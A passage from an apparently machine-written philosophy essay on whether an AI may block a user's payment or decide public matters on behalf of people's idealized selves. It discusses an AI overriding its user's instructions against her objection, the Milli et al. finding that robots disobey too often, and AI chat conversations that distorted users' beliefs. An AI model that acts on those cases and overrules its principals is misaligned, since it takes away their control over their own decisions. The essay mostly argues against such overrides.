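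This stops the regress, but it may stop in more than one place. Let E(P) be the procedure that Ana would choose after going through procedure P. A steady state is a procedure for which E(P) = P. Suppose the Ana who has read the financial file thinks a week in the kitchen would only cloud her judgment, so she chooses the file. The Ana who has spent a week in the kitchen thinks the file leaves out everything important, so she chooses the kitchen. Then E(file) = file and E(kitchen) = kitchen. Each Ana approves of the procedure that informed her, but one refuses to invest and the other invests. The designers' starting point determines which of them the AI consults.

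Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable end points, and he is content as long as people end up somewhere good to live. That may be a reasonable attitude to an unavoidable choice about humanity's future. But it doesn't settle Ana's case, because she was trying to work out whether it is good to end up with savings or with a grateful brother.

Lang finds a similar problem in letting users personalize the rules by which an adviser accepts changes in their values. If a user's view of those rules changed, the adviser would have to use the old rules to judge whether the change was genuine. If it judged that the change was genuine, it would give up the rules it had just used.

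The regress would also end if the actual Ana chose the procedure. She could tell the AI, "Show me the accounts, make me visit him, then ask me again." She might choose badly, but no one would have to explain what entitled her to choose.

### Who does the coercing

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask what might be wrong with letting experts decide the values that constrain an AI. They separate authority from coercion, much as Estlund separates authority from legitimacy. A car that won't exceed a certain speed makes its driver go slower without commanding her to. Similarly, an AI can block Ana's payment without claiming that she has a duty to obey it.

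Steingrüber and Baum argue that if such constraints do coerce people, the primary coercer is the person or organization that defined the constraints, and the AI is only the means. The coercion is indirect, but they compare it to an abusive partner's limiting what someone can do with her own bank account. On this view, Ana's complaint about variant D should go to the people who gave the AI the power to block her and decided when it should use that power.

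Steingrüber and Baum define coercive power as the power to restrict people's freedom to act as they desire. By that definition, Ana's AI coerces her when it blocks the payment, because she desires to send the money. A defender might object that Steingrüber and Baum are thinking of an AI that applies other people's values, as when an assistant refuses to buy meat for a user who sees nothing wrong with eating it, whereas Ana's AI applies her own. That difference could affect whether the block is justified, but it doesn't change whether the block is coercive.

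The designers may not be the only people responsible. A software company might sell a system that only predicts what customers would want on reflection, and a bank might connect it to the payment system and set it to stop transfers above 50,000 euros. The bank would then have set the constraint that binds Ana. The company shaped the prediction, but it would have coerced nobody if the bank had shown Ana that prediction and let her decide.

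Steingrüber and Baum also think that a constraint coerces only if people can't easily get around it. An assistant that won't buy meat is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket if its user can shop elsewhere or use a different assistant. This comparison seems a little too lenient toward Ana's AI, since the supermarket isn't holding her money. But it matters whether she can make the transfer herself at a branch that afternoon. If every bank in the country uses the same system, she can't avoid the constraint by switching banks.

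They suggest making several AIs with different values available for every purpose. Ana could then choose for herself between a system that informs her with spreadsheets and one that sends her to the kitchen, knowing roughly what each was likely to conclude.

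## What a person's actual permission and veto can settle

If Ana picks her AI from several, knowing roughly how each will judge, she gives it actual permission, which no idealized Ana can give. A defender of self-sourced authority might think the argument lacked only this permission, since the AI follows her better-informed judgment and she did tell it to.

Whether a person's permission is enough depends on what she agreed to. Letting an AI warn her is very different from letting it refuse her requests for ten years, even if she objects during that time.

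### From advice to override

We can order the things an AI might do about Ana's 60,000 euros by how much each takes from her:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What authorizes it | What Ana can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (variant A) | Warns her, then pays when she repeats the instruction | Hardly anything needs authorizing | Ignore the advice |
| Warning with delay | Warns her and waits three days | Her agreement to a waiting period, or a good reason to think she lacks a fact | Invest three days later |
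| Reversible default | Keeps the money unless she says otherwise | Her acceptance of the default | Reverse it with one instruction |
| Revocable delegation | Decides without asking her | Her standing permission | Withdraw the permission |
| Binding commitment | Holds the money despite her objection, for a period she agreed to | Her earlier decision, if it still binds her | Wait for the period to end |
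| Override (variant D) | Blocks the payment despite her objection, with no earlier agreement | Nothing that Ana has decided | Object |

If Ana doesn't respond to the AI's notice because she is on holiday and hasn't read it, her silence isn't consent. The AI has to rely on her having accepted the default earlier and on her being able to reverse it easily.

In Variant C, the AI delays the payment under a rule that Ana signed last year. This variant could belong in either of two rows. If she can cancel the rule by phone today, the rule is a revocable delegation, and the AI must pay once she cancels. If she agreed that the AI should ignore her cancellation for two weeks, the rule is a binding commitment.

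An AI can decline some instructions without falling into the last row. An accountant, for example, may decline to send a client's money himself, as long as he hands back the checkbook. Variant D is an override because the AI keeps control of the account after Ana has told it what to do with her money.

### What her consent leaves for the idealized self to do

Actual permission creates a dilemma for anyone who wants the authority to come from the idealized self:

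1. Once Ana has heard the AI's verdict, either she ratifies it or she does not.
2. If she ratifies it, her actual consent authorizes the AI to act, and the idealization has served as advice.
3. If she does not, the AI can appeal only to its knowledge of what she would choose, and the question of what makes it boss returns.
4. So in neither case does her idealized judgment give the AI authority.

The second premise is a little too simple. Ana might approve verdicts she hasn't heard by telling the AI to do whatever she would want if she had read everything. The AI then acts on her idealized judgment without asking her, so that judgment does more than advise her. But she gave the AI that job, much as a patient might approve a predictor in advance. Similarly, an investor who tells her broker to buy whatever is in a stock index lets the index determine what the broker may buy. Nobody thinks the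 index has authority over her, and it stops determining the broker's purchases as soon as she cancels the order.

The third premise leaves out consent that Ana gives at other times. She might thank the AI next year for blocking the payment, or she might have agreed to the block last year. *Fickle consent* (Dougherty 2013) has an example that covers both possibilities. Bethany gives someone permission to take a shortcut across her lawn, then withdraws it because she wrongly believes that he took her garden gnome. He can prove who the real thief is, and he knows that she will later say it would have been fine to cross, but he still may not cross today.

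Bethany agreed earlier, will agree later, and would agree now if she knew about the thief. Her present refusal outweighs all of this, even though it rests on a mistake. Similarly, the AI controls Ana's money only because she lets it, and when she tells it to pay, she withdraws its permission to hold the money back.

Dougherty limits his claim to refusals by people in a suitable state of mind, outside binding contracts. He also allows that something other than consent, such as the need to escape a violent mob, can justify crossing the lawn. So the example shows that the AI can't justify blocking the payment by pointing to what Ana agreed to before or will agree to later, but not that an AI may never block a payment.

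Dougherty argues that people do better under a rule that gives priority to present refusals. It lets them correct their mistakes, and others can find out what they want by asking them rather than relying on memory. He thinks the obvious explanation, that ignoring Ana's present refusal would violate her autonomy, is circular. She made last year's decision too, so following it would also let her govern her own life.

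The point about memory is weaker when an AI is involved, because the AI can keep an exact record of what Ana signed. Dougherty himself says that explicit contracts can bind partly because everyone can see their terms. But the point about mistakes still holds, because Ana may not have imagined when she signed the rule that the first person it stopped would be her brother.

### Binding a later self

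Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold her to her present decision even if she later tries to take it back.

Such contracts are used mainly in psychiatry. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) retells the story of Lucy, a professor of microbiology who has schizophrenia. Medication keeps her well, but after a long period without symptoms she decides she no longer needs it and stops taking it. She grows distrustful, then paranoid, and ends up living on the streets until a police officer takes her to an emergency room. Doctors stabilize her, she goes back to work, and the cycle starts again. While she is well, Lucy might want to instruct her doctors to treat her at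 the first signs of relapse, even if she refuses it then.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares how three countries handle these directives. Dutch law allows them for anyone aged 16 or over if an independent physician confirms the patient's mental capacity. The patient must write the directive with her clinician and state when treatment should begin, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. German law doesn't let patients order their own involuntary treatment. England and Wales have no specific provision, though doctors can take a written request into account.

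Many patients support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82%) supported self-binding, and 89% of the supporters explained that illness distorted their thinking. Another 65 (12%) rejected it, and 26 of those said that their thinking when unwell was valid. The true level of support may be lower, because only about 6% of the people on the charity mailing list used for the survey completed it, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

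Most supporters wanted protection for times when they could not think clearly. It is harder to justify enforcing a contract against someone who is still competent, as Ana is. Bielby calls such agreements "competence-insensitive" in *Ulysses arrangements in psychiatric treatment*. Scholten and colleagues hold that doctors may not overrule a patient who has capacity, whatever she signed. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, reach the same conclusion about patients who ask doctors to detain them so that they can't act on suicidal impulses. They argue that even if a patient chose the paternalism herself, staff who enforce the contract are still using force on a competent person who has changed her mind.

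Standing and Lawlor disagree because competence comes in degrees. Someone approaching a relapse may pass the usual test and still be less competent than she was when she signed, which is a reason to give the contract more weight. They also want the restraint to be temporary. In their version of the story, the crew could tell Ulysses he is free to return to the Sirens once he can no longer hear them.

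This is a good argument in Lucy's case, but it gives little support to an AI that wants to hold Ana to her rule. She is no less competent than she was last year, and she knows more about the restaurant after reading the file. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* similarly argues that the usual reason for a Ulysses contract doesn't apply to people who receive animal organs, because they don't expect a period of impaired judgment.

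Ana might reply that she does expect one, because she agrees to anything when her brother calls in tears. Dougherty discusses a similar case by Andy Egan, whose "Subtle Sirens" leave their listeners calm and rational but change what they care about, so that they want only to keep listening. Dougherty thinks the crew should untie a Ulysses who has heard this song, since they are holding a rational man against his will. When Dougherty asked the audience at a philosophy conference, 27 people thought the crew could keep Ulysses tied up and 10 thought they could not.

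### Why an earlier decision is better than a hypothetical one

Even if Ana's rule can't bind her while she is competent, it gives the AI a much better case for a delay than a prediction of what she would want if she were informed. When she signed the rule, she knew she was giving someone power over her, and she could set limits or refuse. The rule also gives other people terms to hold the AI to, which a prediction doesn't.

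The wording of the rule also matters. Suppose Ana agreed that any payment above 20,000 euros to a relative must wait fourteen days. Anyone can tell when this rule applies and when it ends, without a model of her mind. If she had instead told the AI to stop any payment that her better-informed self would refuse, only the AI could say when the rule applied, so she would have let it decide how much power it had. The Dutch requirement that patients state the circumstances and the maximum duration guards against this.

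Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes the further condition that a person has authority to bind her later self only if her earlier decision better expresses the values she still has than her later decision does. If Ana signed the rule after a quarrel with her brother and has since made up with him, the rule may fail this test. The condition is reasonable, but somebody has to apply it, and if the AI does so over Ana's objection, it is again telling her which of her decisions is really hers.

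*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) argues that these contracts protect a psychiatric patient's authenticity rather than her power to govern herself, a distinction close to Enoch's between nonalienation and sovereignty. On that view, enforcing a contract may keep Ana true to her values, but it doesn't count as giving her the final say.

She can also restrain herself without having an AI overrule her. Dougherty suggests promising to accept a penalty for backing out, such as mowing an enemy's lawn for a year. Ana could also put her savings in an account that doesn't allow withdrawals for two years. The bank would then refuse to release the money early because of the contract, without claiming to know what she really wanted.

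### The case against relying on her veto

So far the actual Ana has had the final say on everything except where she has validly given it up. Critics can object that she may not deserve it if she is ignorant, has been manipulated, or has relied on the AI for so long that she no longer forms her own judgments.

Some of these defects do weaken an instruction. If a fraudster imitates the voice of Ana's brother and she orders a payment, she hasn't decided to give money to a fraudster, so an AI that holds the payment back isn't overruling such a decision. But the AI should then tell her about the fraud and ask again, because her mistake doesn't give it a general right to decide for her.

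Dependence on the AI is a more serious problem, because it could spoil her consent as well as her veto. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They searched for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to it. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test when the scale has only four levels.

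Severe cases were rare. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software development. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

These figures measure risk, since a user who asks Claude what to do may get advice that fits her values. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The real rates may be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice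 may never come back to say so.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received a below-average share, probably because many of those users had noticed the problem.

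This makes approval weak evidence that an AI has understood someone. If Ana ratifies nearly every verdict and gives the AI top marks, it may be serving her well or telling her what she likes to hear. The dilemma's second premise therefore holds only if her ratification is informed and free, and clicking "agree" doesn't guarantee that it is either.

The same evidence gives little support for letting the AI overrule her. In many of these conversations, the AI caused the distortion or took over decisions that the user should have made. One user regretted sending a message that Claude wrote and said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Giving the AI more power would hardly have helped that user.

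### When an AI shapes the wants it serves

An AI could also change what Ana wants without telling her anything false. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences through their dealings with other people and with technology. Even the wording of a question can influence the answer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. Ana might say yes if an AI asks whether she wants to protect her savings, but no if it asks whether she wants to turn her brother down, even though both questions are about the same payment.

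Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI can become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce", and that the choices people make with its help are then poor evidence of their welfare.

Suppose Ana approves 60% of the AI's verdicts in its first year and 95% in its fifth. The AI may have learned what she wants, or, as Lang feared, she may have changed to fit its description of her. She could find out more by writing down her own decision before she sees each verdict, or by managing without the AI for a few months.

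Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AIs influence people's preferences over time, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to people on reflection. These aims are sensible, but somebody has to judge whether Ana's values are developing well, and a company that does this for her has taken on more power than one that merely blocks a payment. Influence is also a problem for the idealized self, because if the AI has spent five years shaping Ana, a model of that self built from her recent messages will include the AI's influence.

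### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of when a robot should follow orders. In the model, a person knows what she values and the robot does not. She gives it an order at each step, and it can obey or do something else. She usually orders what is best by her own values but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to exp(Q(*a*)/β), where Q(*a*) is how good the action is for her. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, she orders almost at random.

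The robot uses her orders to estimate her values and then does what seems best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues define its autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[value to her of what the robot does − value to her of what she ordered].

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, so it can't do better than she does. If she makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is correct, the best possible robot does better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it also learns more slowly from her orders.

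As the robot's estimate approaches the truth, it follows the person's orders only when they are the best ones. It then treats an order as information about her, not as a command. She therefore has no authority over the robot by Viehoff's test, on which a directive with authority can bind even when it is mistaken.

The results change when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose that, for Ana, investing in the restaurant scores −3 for financial risk and +5 for helping her brother, a total of 2, and keeping the money scores 0. An AI that knows only about the risk gives investing a score of −3, so it treats her order to invest as a mistake and keeps the money. For that decision, Δ = 0 − 2 = −2, so she would have been better off with an AI that simply obeyed.

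Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. They concluded that designers should eventually aim for machines that judge when to obey, but that for now machines should "err on the side of obedience".

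They also suggested how a robot might detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys for a trial period, and after each order it checks whether its estimate from that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. With a suitable estimation method, a robot with a complete model should almost always pass this check. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. So if an AI can't make sense of Ana's gifts to her brother under any weighting of risk and return, it should suspect that its model is incomplete before it suspects that she is making a mistake.

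Later work casts doubt on two of the model's assumptions. Milli and colleagues treat the person's values as fixed, while Kanwal and Tran describe a system whose actions change both the world and what the person wants. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that her orders may reflect what the machine told her earlier. If so, the machine learns partly from its own influence.

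The model also assigns the same value to a robot's action in a given situation whether or not Ana ordered it. If she cares about making this decision herself, the model omits something that matters to her, and a robot built on it may disobey her too often.

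## Whether authority over oneself extends to decisions that bind others

Ana can insist on sending her brother 60,000 euros because the money is hers. The payment affects him, but he has no claim on her savings. She can't insist in the same way that the city close his street to cars, because that would bind the people who live and park there, and her authority over her own money doesn't extend to what they may do.

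Even Caplan, who wants economists to have more say in politics, accepts a limit of this kind. In Cato Unbound (2006), he writes that he would leave a person free to ruin his own life, even if he knew what was best for that person. But he won't give a majority the same freedom, because if voters support price controls on gasoline, people who opposed them must put up with the shortages too. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (Landa and Pevnick, 2019) draws a similar line between flying an airliner and water-skiing. Nobody objects to exams for airline pilots, because pilots have power over other people's lives, whereas a bad water-skier mostly endangers herself.

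Caplan uses this limit to argue for experts, but it also restricts self-sourced authority. If an AI only exercises Ana's authority over herself, it can't have more authority than she has:

1. A person's authority over herself covers only what is hers to decide.
2. Laws, and decisions that an AI makes for a whole city or country, also bind other people.
3. So even a perfect reading of Ana's better-informed judgment shows only what one person would favor for everyone.
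4. Where people's better-informed judgments differ, the AI needs a rule for combining them.
5. No one's authority over herself includes the power to set that rule for everyone else.
6. So the authority to impose the combined decision, if there is any, must come from somewhere else.

People can pool their authority by agreeing on a rule, as five friends do when they rent a house and decide to vote on the chores. The authority then comes from their actual agreement, and their idealized selves add nothing to it.

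A defender might try to avoid the fourth step by giving each person an AI that handles only her own affairs. Yudkowsky replies that the programmers would still have to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. He worries in particular that an AI following only a six-month-old's extrapolated wishes might steer the child away from becoming a human adult, since it is the parents who want that. He begins with everyone's wishes together partly because he thinks a collective system could later decide to leave individuals alone, whereas an individual system could never revise its initial rules.

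### How coherent extrapolated volition combines wishes

The word "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition refers to agreement among people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky's system would act where many of these wishes strongly agree and none strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, strength and clarity count as well as numbers. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the system should leave their options open.

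In Arbital's examples, the system should stop an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone, however well informed, would want that stopped. It shouldn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings, because well-informed people may still disagree about them.

Yudkowsky expects people's extrapolated judgments to agree more than their actual ones, partly because some disputes rest on factual mistakes that better information would remove. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. But he admits that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the system should fail rather than force an answer.

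He also considers a final check by a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Arbital describes putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else they could use to adjust the result. This might prevent a catastrophe while giving the judge little power to shape the future. But a yes would show only that one tolerant person found the outcome bearable, which would not by itself give the system a right over people who object.

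### Three informed neighbors and one street

Suppose the city asks an AI to decide the future of the street outside the restaurant. The city could close it to cars, add a bus lane, or keep the parking spaces. The AI has perfect models of three residents, Ana, Ben and Carla. Their informed selves know all the same facts but care about different things. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rate the options like this:

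| | Close to cars | Bus lane | Keep parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed Ana** | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| **Informed Ben** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Informed Carla** | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 16 | 18 | 15 |

Ana and Carla prefer closing the street to adding a bus lane. Ana and Ben prefer a bus lane to parking. Ben and Carla prefer parking to closing the street. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

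The result therefore depends on the rule:

- If the AI compares two options and then pits the winner against the third, whichever option it saves for last will win. If it starts with the bus lane and parking, the bus lane wins but then loses to closing the street.
- If the AI adds up the ratings, it chooses the bus lane.
- If the AI acts only on strong agreement, it finds none and leaves the street alone. The parking spaces stay, and Carla gets her first choice.

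So holding back isn't neutral when the present arrangement is one of the options in dispute, and adding up the ratings isn't neutral either. Suppose Carla drives her disabled father to a clinic every week, and the AI doubles her ratings because she has more at stake. Parking then wins with 25 points, against 22 for closing the street and 18 for the bus lane. The three sets of preferences don't determine whether her ratings should count double.

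In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, and lets no one person dictate the result. A rule that uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid the problem, but only if someone decides how to compare that strength between people.

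A single person can have circular preferences too. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One of its suggestions is to let this person choose the toppings and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. That works because the pizza belongs to the person choosing, whereas no one has the same standing to choose for Ana, Ben and Carla.

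Their informed selves might instead agree on a rule. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiments should settle it. The comparison fits the street less well, because each neighbor can work out which rule favors her own first choice, so they may disagree about rules just as they do about buses.

The AI also needs a rule for whose wishes to count. Arbital proposes all living people, partly because that is a simple group to agree on. But a comment under the entry lists alternatives, including all the humans who have ever lived, every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, or people in proportion to their current influence. Even for one street, the city would have to decide whether to count commuters who live elsewhere but would ride the bus.

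### When the informed self loses

Suppose the AI adds up the ratings and chooses the bus lane, which the actual Carla opposes and the informed Carla ranked last. The AI's defenders can't tell Carla that she would have agreed if she were better informed, though they could at least say this about Ana when the AI blocked her payment.

Yudkowsky accepts that his system might let a majority bind a minority. If 80% of humanity agreed on one thing and 20% on another, he writes, the majority might even vote to disenfranchise the minority. When a reader told him this kind of coercion didn't sound right, he replied that writing inalienable rights into the system would mean deciding for humanity which rights are inalienable, and that he might get some wrong. He hoped the Last Judge would stop anything terrible and guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would add a bill of rights.

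Yudkowsky wants his system to "shut up and help" and doesn't claim that it has a right to command people, so Carla would have no duty to change her mind. But the AI would still get the street repainted, and she could ask whether it may do that over her objection.

The parliamentary model that Arbital takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom is meant to protect minorities. The supporters of each view get a share of influence and can use more of it on the issues they care about most. A small group that cares strongly about animals could then protect them from a majority that is only mildly interested in hurting them.

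In Bostrom's original version, bargaining starts from the prospect that a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives dangerous power to people who want others to suffer. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that the other 99% would create a heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the 99%, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore have reason to give the 1% almost anything to avoid the random choice. Yudkowsky accepted this correction in a 2023 note added to the Arbital entry.

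Arbital suggests another safeguard, in which the idealized selves of the project's contributors would vote yes or no on what humanity's idealized selves had chosen. If they voted no, the AI would recalculate, leaving out the parts of people that would act alone and without concern for others if they had the power, and the contributors' idealized selves would vote again. This might prevent some horrors, but it gives the people who built the system a veto that Carla doesn't have, and she could reasonably ask what entitles them to it.

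### When every informed self agrees

The AI's case is strongest when every resident's informed self would close the street. The AI then needs no rule for combining their judgments, and it overrides no one's informed judgment.

If the residents' idealized judgments all favored closing the street, that would be good evidence that it should close, especially if the residents had very different values. The evidence would be weaker if the AI's way of informing people pushed them all in the same direction, just as thermometers with the same calibration error can agree and all be wrong.

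Estlund discusses contractualist theories, on which a law is just if nobody could object to its principles in a certain imaginary choice. Everyone in that choice has a veto, so on such a theory the unanimous agreement of suitably idealized people could be part of what makes a policy just, and not only evidence that it is.

But a just policy still needs someone who is entitled to impose it. A retired accountant might design a perfectly fair tax, but she still may not collect it from her neighbors. If the actual residents voted last month to keep the parking, the fact that their informed selves would agree to remove it suggests that the vote was a mistake, but it doesn't entitle the AI to correct it. Enoch's dictatorship would not become a democracy even if everyone shared the deep commitments it suits, because a democracy needs people's actual authorization.

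Some actions that affect people don't need their authorization. An AI that stopped a machine from turning people into paperclips would be defending them, like a passerby who pulls a child out of the road. It wouldn't need authority over them or knowledge of what their informed selves thought. Closing a street does need authorization, because it tells people where they may not drive.

### A believer and her informed self

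The residents could also doubt the report that their informed selves all agree. Like the claim to know what Ana would choose, this report is a claim to expertise, so it can justify coercion only if it meets Estlund's requirement of qualified acceptability.

Teresa, a practicing Catholic, lives on the same street. Every Good Friday, a procession from her parish stops the traffic. The AI proposes to end the procession so that the buses can run, and reports that the informed version of every resident agrees. This includes the informed version of Teresa, who lost her faith after studying biblical history and the psychology of belief.

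The AI may be right about how Teresa would react to those studies, but she can deny that the woman who reacted that way is better informed. She thinks prayer and Church teaching are ways of learning about God. If the AI treats them only as causes of her belief, then in her view it has taken information away from her. To accept the AI's claim, she would first have to accept its view of what counts as information, which is much of what believers and atheists disagree about.

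Her objection seems neither crazy nor vicious, and it can count even if it is mistaken. Estlund says he doesn't argue that such religious objections are qualified, so someone who thinks all religious belief disqualifies an objection could reject this premise. But suppose a seminary built the system, and it told an atheist that his informed self, having properly considered revelation, goes to Mass. Few atheists would accept this as a reason for laws based on Catholic doctrine.

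No procedure can be neutral about what it treats as evidence. A defender could reply that this one is neutral because, if Catholicism is true, knowing more would lead people to it. Yudkowsky says something similar about any moral argument that every open-minded person must accept. But in one of his examples, Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates no one. Yudkowsky's extrapolation keeps Fred's wish to be free of hatred but has him realize that the celestial beings are a myth. They surely are, but Teresa has good reason to ask which of her beliefs the procedure would also treat as myths.

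People may accept such a procedure only because each group expects the result to prove it right. When Yudkowsky imagines Islamist terrorists building his system, he hopes they will expect it to lead to the triumph of Islam. He doesn't want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists", because they might then be tempted to change the system. Arbital notes that people can agree on a procedure more easily before it gives an answer, or if they never learn the answer. If people's agreement depends on not knowing the result, it gives Teresa little reason to accept that result once she knows it.

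Her objection has limits. If the AI says that an informed Teresa would avoid the street because a gas main is leaking, she can believe it without settling any religious question. Landa and Pevnick observe that reasonable people can agree about who is qualified to fly a plane, even though they disagree about who is qualified to exercise political power.

### Why an election can bind the people who lose it

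Teresa could also lose her procession in an ordinary vote. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan asks why being outvoted should be any better. He writes that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it must be more arrogant to do so when you don't.

Estlund grants that majorities rule over minorities, but he thinks the procedure they use can make their rule legitimate. He compares an election to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him partly because trials are reasonably good, though fallible, at finding the truth. Similarly, a democratic law can require someone to pay somewhat more tax than is just. A coin toss would be equally fair to everyone, but it wouldn't have the same moral force, because it has no tendency to produce good decisions.

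Estlund's defense of democracy includes a modest claim about knowledge. He thinks people with qualified points of view can all agree that democratic arrangements have some tendency to produce good decisions, without agreeing that any particular group of citizens knows best.

A defender can fairly reply that the AI follows a procedure too. It could count everyone equally without ranking any citizen as wiser than another, since it compares each person only with her own informed self. This avoids Estlund's complaint about Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes. But to accept the AI's procedure, Teresa has to accept its account of what she would believe if she were informed, including that she would give up her religion. An election doesn't require this of her, because the officials count the vote she cast.

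Estlund adds that when some people have more votes than others, they rule the rest "formally and permanently", whereas under majority rule a person is in the minority only on a particular decision. Landa and Pevnick reply that elected representatives also rule everyone else between elections. They also argue that changing the rulers is not enough to make such an arrangement acceptable. If a country held an IQ test every four years and let only the top tenth vote, the rulers would change, but the arrangement would still be objectionable.

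They are right that taking turns isn't enough. But after losing a vote, Teresa can also try to persuade her neighbors and help elect a different council. If the AI's models are as good as its defenders hope, she has no comparable way to change its decision. It has already considered how her neighbors would respond to her best arguments, so persuading the actual neighbors would make no difference.

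Caplan doesn't accept even Estlund's modest claim for democracy, and Estlund himself says that people with a shared prejudice could do worse than a coin toss. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that citizens have a right to competent government. It concedes that limiting the vote to competent people seems to fail the test of qualified acceptability but holds that doing so would still be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

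A defender of the AI could borrow this argument and say that following people's informed judgments is less unjust than following their mistakes. That would be a serious consideration if the AI really made much better decisions. But the argument would base the AI's authority on competence rather than on Teresa's informed self, and it would support a council of wise economists just as well if their decisions were equally good.

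A majority's authority still has limits. In Cato Unbound's *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (2006), Estlund says, for example, that a majority may not boil anyone in oil. He denies only that a majority's mistake is always enough to justify others in overruling it. A court, or perhaps an AI, might rightly block a law that took the vote away from Catholics. The law's effect on Catholics would justify blocking it, even if everyone's informed self had approved it.
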